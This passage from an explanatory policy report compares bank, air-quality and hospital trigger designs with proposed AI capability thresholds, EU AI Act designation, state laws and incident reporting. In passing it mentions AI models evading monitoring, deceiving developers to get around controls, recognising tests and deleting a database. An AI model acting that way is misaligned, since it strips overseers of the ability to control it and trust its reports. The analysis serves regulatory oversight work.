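Later studies support parts of this account. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones. Mariathasan and Merrouche's *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2020) compared the ratios under Basel II, the 2004 version of the rules. The risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio when it was high. Outside Basel II, the two performed about equally well. In older American data, simple ratios predicted failure about as well as risk-weighted ones over one or two years, but less well over longer periods.

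McKinsey's *A better way to measure bank risk* conflicts more with the speech. It found that the best predictor of distress in 2007–2009 was a risk-weighted ratio that counted only tangible common equity, a strict definition of capital. The conflict is smaller than it first appears, because Haldane and Madouros also found that simpler and stricter definitions of capital predicted failure better. Part of the old ratio's weakness may have come from what banks could count as capital, not from the risk weights.

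Haldane and Madouros also tested how much data a detailed rule needs. They fitted a model with five indicators of bank health to random samples of American banks, then used it to predict failures among other banks. With 100 banks in the sample, the model did worse than any one of its indicators alone, and worse than giving every bank the same average chance of failure. With 1,000 banks, it did better than giving every bank the same chance, but a single measure of liquid assets still predicted failures better than the model. A model with more indicators has more weights to estimate, and a small sample makes each estimate unreliable.

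This argument is weaker for anyone choosing a rule in advance, because researchers identified the liquidity measure and the leverage ratio as good predictors after they knew which banks had failed. Haldane and Madouros accept that choosing simple rules well takes experience and good judgement.

Basel III, the version agreed in 2010, uses both ratios together with liquidity requirements. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested simple thresholds, separately and in combination, on data for global banks from 2005 and 2006. As they explain in a summary, their results generally support using a small set of different metrics rather than just one. Sujit Kapadia, one of the team, had also worked on the research behind the speech.

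The two ratios protect against different mistakes. If officials give a dangerous asset a low weight, the leverage ratio still counts it in full. If a bank swaps government bonds for risky loans, its leverage ratio stays the same but its risk-weighted ratio falls. Neither ratio covers every risk. The Mercatus Center points out that Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, held large amounts of government-backed securities with low or zero risk weights and had not protected itself against rising interest rates. A leverage ratio would have counted those securities in full but also missed their fall in value if the accounts still listed them at their purchase price.

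### Three designs for an AI trigger

An AI developer could copy the AQI by dividing each capability score by its own threshold and reporting the largest result. With the earlier thresholds, the coder would score 100/40 = 2.5 for its time horizon and the evader 80/60 ≈ 1.3 for situational awareness, so both would exceed the limit of 1. Naming the capability behind the largest result, as air quality officials name the main pollutant, would help the developer choose the right safeguard.

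The AQI's weakness with mixtures would matter more here, because some dangers need several capabilities together. For each such danger, the developer could take the lowest ratio among the required capabilities, then report the highest result across all dangers. This gives one number without letting strength in one capability make up for the lack of another. It still depends on a correct list of dangers and on thresholds that represent similar levels of harm, which AI researchers do not yet have.

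A second design would follow NEWS2 and combine a composite index with an exception for an extreme score on a skill such as evading monitoring. The hospital evidence suggests setting the exception's cut-off high or attaching a milder response to it. How strict the exception should be depends on the cost of a miss. If it produces 1,000 false alarms for each extra danger it catches, it is worthwhile only when a miss costs more than 1,000 false alarms. If each false alarm led to $10 million of extra testing, a miss would have to cost more than $10 billion, the lower end of the damage that Karnofsky considers worth a commitment. If each led to $200 million of safeguards, a miss would have to cost more than $200 billion.

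Bank rules pair a detailed measure, the risk-weighted ratio, with a crude one that is harder to adjust, the leverage ratio. AI safeguards could pair capability tests with training compute in the same way. Compute does not depend on how hard testers try or which tasks they choose, so it would catch a large model that scored suspiciously low, while capability tests would catch a small model that had become dangerous through better algorithms. Koessler and colleagues' proposal to use compute as a first filter is similar, but under the bank model a developer would have to satisfy both limits at all times.

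### Fewer past events and less passive subjects

None of these designs would have as much evidence behind it as the originals. The Portsmouth study covered about 1,560 adverse outcomes, enough to distinguish a rule that caught 93.6% of them from one that caught 96.3%. With ten outcomes, the two rules would be expected to catch 9.4 and 9.6, too small a difference to show which was better. AI has had no strict loss of control and only a few serious incidents, so developers cannot fit weights to past disasters or find the level at which one extreme score is as dangerous as a high total.

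This lack of data is a good reason to avoid elaborate formulas, as Haldane and Madouros advise for banks. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues likewise found in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* that simple methods can do better when data are limited. The lack of data does not favour a single capability metric over a short list of separate thresholds, because both are simple. Someone would still have to choose the metric before seeing which one predicts danger.

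A hospital can also review a missed case and adjust the threshold for later patients, but nobody could do that after a strict loss of control. A miss is therefore much worse relative to a false alarm than it is in a hospital, and a cut-off that balances workload well for doctors could be far too high for a developer.

The other important difference is that banks change their behaviour in response to capital rules, as AI developers may in response to capability thresholds, whereas measuring a storm's wind does not affect the storm. From 1869, American regulators asked banks for reports on surprise dates so that they could not make their accounts look better beforehand. An AI regulator could ask for the scores of a developer's strongest internal model on a date not announced in advance. That would make it harder for the company to prepare, but the model might still recognise the test.

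## How regulators combine several signals

Most laws on advanced AI start with a threshold for training compute and then add other signals. The threshold's role is similar to that of the leverage ratio in banking.

### Why laws start with compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two choices it makes before training, the number of parameters in the model (N, its adjustable values) and the number of tokens in the training data (D, words or pieces of words). For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

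C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Developers can estimate this figure before training, so a regulator can learn that a large model is coming before there is anything to test. The regulator can also check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

A fixed training-compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model with 3.7 × 10²³ operations and stay far below the threshold. Cheaper hardware also lets more companies exceed 10²⁵ with models that are no longer near the frontier. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold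 dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Training compute also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses while answering.

These faults call for opposite corrections, since a lower threshold would catch small, efficient models and a higher one would spare large, ordinary ones. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* tasks the Commission with amending the threshold when algorithms or hardware improve, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

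### What follows from crossing a threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher than the EU's and add a revenue test. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar state measure.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None, but the Commission can designate models below the threshold | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
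| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Report critical safety incidents; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

These thresholds mainly trigger testing, planning and reporting, and none of them requires a developer to stop training.

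The revenue test measures a company's ability to bear the cost of regulation, not the danger of its models. Combining it with a compute test creates an all-of rule, which applies only to companies that meet both conditions. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars from investors but earned only $100 million could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without California requiring a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

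SB 53's compute threshold determines which developers must have a capability profile, but developers set their own capability thresholds and choose what else goes into the profile. A large developer must explain in its framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also assess the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

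### Designation under Annex XIII

The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

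Either route is enough, so together they form an any-of rule. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes designation as an overall assessment, and the annex does not weight its criteria. This flexibility would let the Commission designate a small model that was unusually good at hacking. It also makes decisions slow and hard to predict, because officials have to argue each case.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* allows a developer to request reassessment of a designation if at least six months have passed since the decision and the developer gives objective, detailed and new reasons.

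### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code always requires them to assess the risk of loss of control, and it groups the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances are resources or opportunities that let a model affect the world, such as internet access. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) quotes the Code's third draft, in which affordances also included the release strategy and human oversight.

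For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers. These must be based on capabilities but may also use propensities or risk estimates, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. According to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, signatories also have to estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier. This forecast provides some lead time, but the developer itself sets the tiers, measures the model and makes the forecast.

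The Code allows lighter tests during development. Developers choose when to run them, for example after using a certain amount of compute or when a model gains new affordances. They then carry out a full assessment before release.

Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control covers small failures such as the coding agent's deletion of a database. Stix and colleagues argue that it should not, because the Code defines systemic risks as having a significant impact on the EU market and being able to spread through the supply chain. A single deleted database meets neither condition. Their reading keeps the category useful, but regulators would still want to know about small failures that could recur for many customers.

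### A capability score for the AI Act

The AI Act allows the use of benchmarks to decide whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", but it doesn't specify a formula. The most detailed proposal for one comes from an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study does not represent the Commission's position, though the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection that includes it to inform policy under the Act.

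In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combine benchmark results into a weighted score. They calculate the weights with principal component analysis, a relative of the factor analysis described earlier. Principal component analysis finds the combination of scores that best separates models. Their example uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks. They multiply a model's result on each benchmark (a fraction between 0 and 1) by that benchmark's weight in the table, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

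| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 1.98 |

The team uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as its reference, which puts the threshold at 0.99. It leaves the actual choice to the regulator.

The formula lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a model that scores 10 percentage points lower on HumanEval can make up the difference with about 6 more points on GPQA-diamond. That is reasonable for a measure of general capability, which is all the formula is meant to be. None of the four benchmarks tests deception or the ability to evade monitoring.

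To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in steps. The first step clears any model below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second clears models below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on the mathematics test. Only the remaining models take the other benchmarks and receive a total score. The percentages are illustrations, but they show how a screen can override the total. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and perfect results on the other three benchmarks would score 3.96, far above the threshold, yet the first step would clear it. A real model is unlikely to be that lopsided, but one trained mainly on code could have a milder imbalance.

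Smaller tests are also less precise. The study suggests using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks are a random sample, a score of 80% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 1.8 points on 500. A safeguard trigger also needs the best possible elicitation, which the study does not require because its aim is to compare models.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the details to become outdated quickly. They recommend replacing benchmarks and resetting the threshold every six months, and would treat a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. Planning for replacement was prudent, since OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores within months of the study. The regulator could also lower the ceiling of a benchmark with faulty tasks, which would have been necessary for SWE-bench Verified.

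Resetting the threshold creates a different problem for loss of control. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. If the frontier gains 14 points a year on an index and the regulator raises the threshold by 7 points every six months, a model that starts 5 points above the threshold will fall below it at the first update, even though its capabilities haven't changed. A relative threshold keeps attention on the newest models, but if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, a growing number of dangerous models will end up below the threshold.

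### Adding propensities and reach

Vanschoren, who also worked on the scoring proposal, argues that general capability is not enough, because a model behind the frontier could still help with cyberattacks or show other dangerous tendencies. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability scores with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly.

A trigger that required both high capability and a demonstrated harmful propensity would miss the weaker but dangerous models that motivate the proposal. Vanschoren's screening stage avoids this by exempting a model only if it falls below the capability threshold and raises no red flags for manipulation or loss of control. Models intended for high-risk uses would get the full tests regardless.

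The tests for those red flags are the weak point. Vanschoren says loss-of-control evaluation is at an early stage. He gives the example of METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure whether a model can or would hide its actions.

Another study in the collection proposes using a model's reach as a signal. Reach affects how far a failure could spread, but it is weak evidence of whether one will happen. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that using reach could bring more companies under regulation and require officials to develop new expertise in monitoring effects on society.

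*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* takes the any-of approach further. Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, assign each system to one of three access tiers according to its capability, autonomy, area of use, and purpose and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates. Compute can raise a system's tier, but neither compute nor a harmless stated purpose can lower it. A developer therefore cannot offset a worrying result with a reassuring one, but false alarms are more common.

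### A cheap tripwire before the full profile

A regulator can reduce false alarms and costs by using a cheap tripwire to decide which models get the full capability profile. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and 2 are dangerous. The tripwire catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 60% of harmless ones, while the full profile catches 90% and clears 95%.

On average, the tripwire flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 dangerous models and 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 harmless ones, so about 9 models need full testing. The profile then catches 1.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 dangerous models and wrongly holds 7.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4 harmless ones. The table compares this with other designs.

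| Design | Full tests | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile for all 20 models | 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Tripwire, then full profile | 9.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| More sensitive tripwire (catches 99%, clears 40%), then full profile | 12.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Full profile for 9 models chosen at random | 9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Tripwire alone | 0 | 1.9 | 7.2 |

The two-stage results assume that the stages make errors independently. If the tripwire misses only dangerous models that the full profile would also miss, the two stages together catch 1.8, as many as full testing of every model, compared with 1.7 if they never miss the same model. Overlap has a larger effect on the number of harmless models held, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.9, depending on whether the profile's false alarms would also have set off the tripwire. Both stages partly measure general ability,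 so some overlap is likely, and a regulator should not assume that two stages will halve the false alarms. They would avoid about 11 full tests whether or not the errors are independent.

That saving may not justify the extra misses if the danger is severe. Compared with the two-stage design, testing everything catches 0.09 more dangerous models, but it requires 10.9 more full tests and holds 0.54 more harmless models. Catching one more dangerous model therefore takes about 121 more tests and 6 more unnecessary holds. At $5 million per test and $200 million per hold, this costs $1.8 billion, well below the $10 billion in damage at the lower end of Karnofsky's range.

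A shortage of evaluators is a better reason for a tripwire. If evaluators can complete only nine full profiles in a year, they cannot test all 20 models. Testing nine at random would catch 0.8 dangerous models on average, less than half as many as they would find with the tripwire.

Compute could determine which models get full capability testing, as Koessler and colleagues propose, but only if few dangerous models fall below the threshold. If half of them did, full testing could catch at most the other half. Adding a short capability test, and fully testing any model flagged by either measure, would reduce the number of dangerous models missed.

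### Incidents as a signal

Some signals, such as incidents, don't require a capability test. An incident shows capability, propensity and opportunity together under real conditions, but it usually comes late.

Laws differ in what they count as an incident. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not meet that part of the definition. Another part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that acts against its instructions.

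The broad definition suits a tripwire, and the narrow one suits a halt. Stix and colleagues think some small deviations could give early warning of more serious ones. They also say loss of control may happen gradually, without anyone being able to identify the moment it occurred. A regulator that waited for injuries could miss such a process entirely.

A clean record is less reassuring than it seems. If 1,000 monitored projects pass without an incident, the true rate could still be about 0.3% per project, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents ((1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same rate would produce about 300 incidents in 100,000 projects. The calculation also assumes that monitors notice every incident and that later projects are no riskier. Both assumptions become less likely to hold as models improve.

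### Research acceleration and limits on use

A regulator can use measured research acceleration, which compute thresholds don't measure, to judge how quickly its other signals are going out of date. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month interval between updates allows as much progress as 11 months used to. The regulator would have to update its thresholds every 3.2 months to keep pace.

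The Loss of Control Playbook by Stix and colleagues relies on limits that apply whatever a model's scores are. They cover three things.

| What to limit | Question for the developer or user | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Is the setting high-stakes, and could a failure spread to connected systems? | Do not use the system to control a power grid |
| Affordances | Does the task need this resource, and what else could the system do with it? | Remove internet access |
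| Permissions | What is the least authority that the task requires? | Let the system read files but not delete them |

The Playbook treats critical infrastructure, military use and AI research as high-stakes settings. Its limits would also reduce the harm from an ordinary malfunction, which Stix and colleagues expect to remain possible even if researchers solve alignment. A capability trigger does not address such malfunctions in models below its threshold.

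These limits can also act as a trigger. For example, a company could require a full assessment whenever an agent gains both network access and authority to act without human approval. Toh and Jain use a similar idea in their five-level autonomy scale. Its highest level covers systems that can acquire resources, create further agents or change their own deployment.

Limits on use are hardest to enforce once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training for less than $200. The modified version may never have been tested, and the developer cannot revoke access to it. The trigger for such models has to take effect before publication, so capability tests matter more for them than for models that a company runs on its own computers.

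### Who measures and who decides

Developers still make most of the measurements. The Code of Practice generally requires them to use independent evaluators too, except in some cases, such as when a developer has searched and found no qualified evaluator. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator rerun the tests. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the developer's stated method, its result would count instead of the developer's.

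Responsibility inside the company matters because someone there has to act on the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Separating these roles means the manager who wants to release a model is not the only person judging whether it is safe.

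Toh and Jain compare three options for who assigns systems to tiers. Developers can act quickly but nobody independent checks them, while legislators have authority but are slow and write coarse rules. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies each system against published criteria. Such a body could measure capability well, but deciding how much risk is acceptable involves weighing harms against benefits for people who had no say in building the model. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

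Regulators can use two thresholds instead of one, a practice Koessler and colleagues describe. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. AI rules could prohibit deployment above the upper threshold and, between the two, require more tests or give the regulator a veto. AI risk estimates are too unreliable for such precise figures, but the same structure could work with capability tiers.

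Any of these rules needs a penalty large enough to make honest reporting worthwhile. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If hiding a high score saved the company $200 million on safeguards, the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount exceeded one in three. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation could not deter it unless there were hundreds of violations, though damage to the company's reputation might.

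Whether the Commission will use these powers depends partly on politics. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that President Trump had threatened the EU with a "very big price" after it announced a fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted officials to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.
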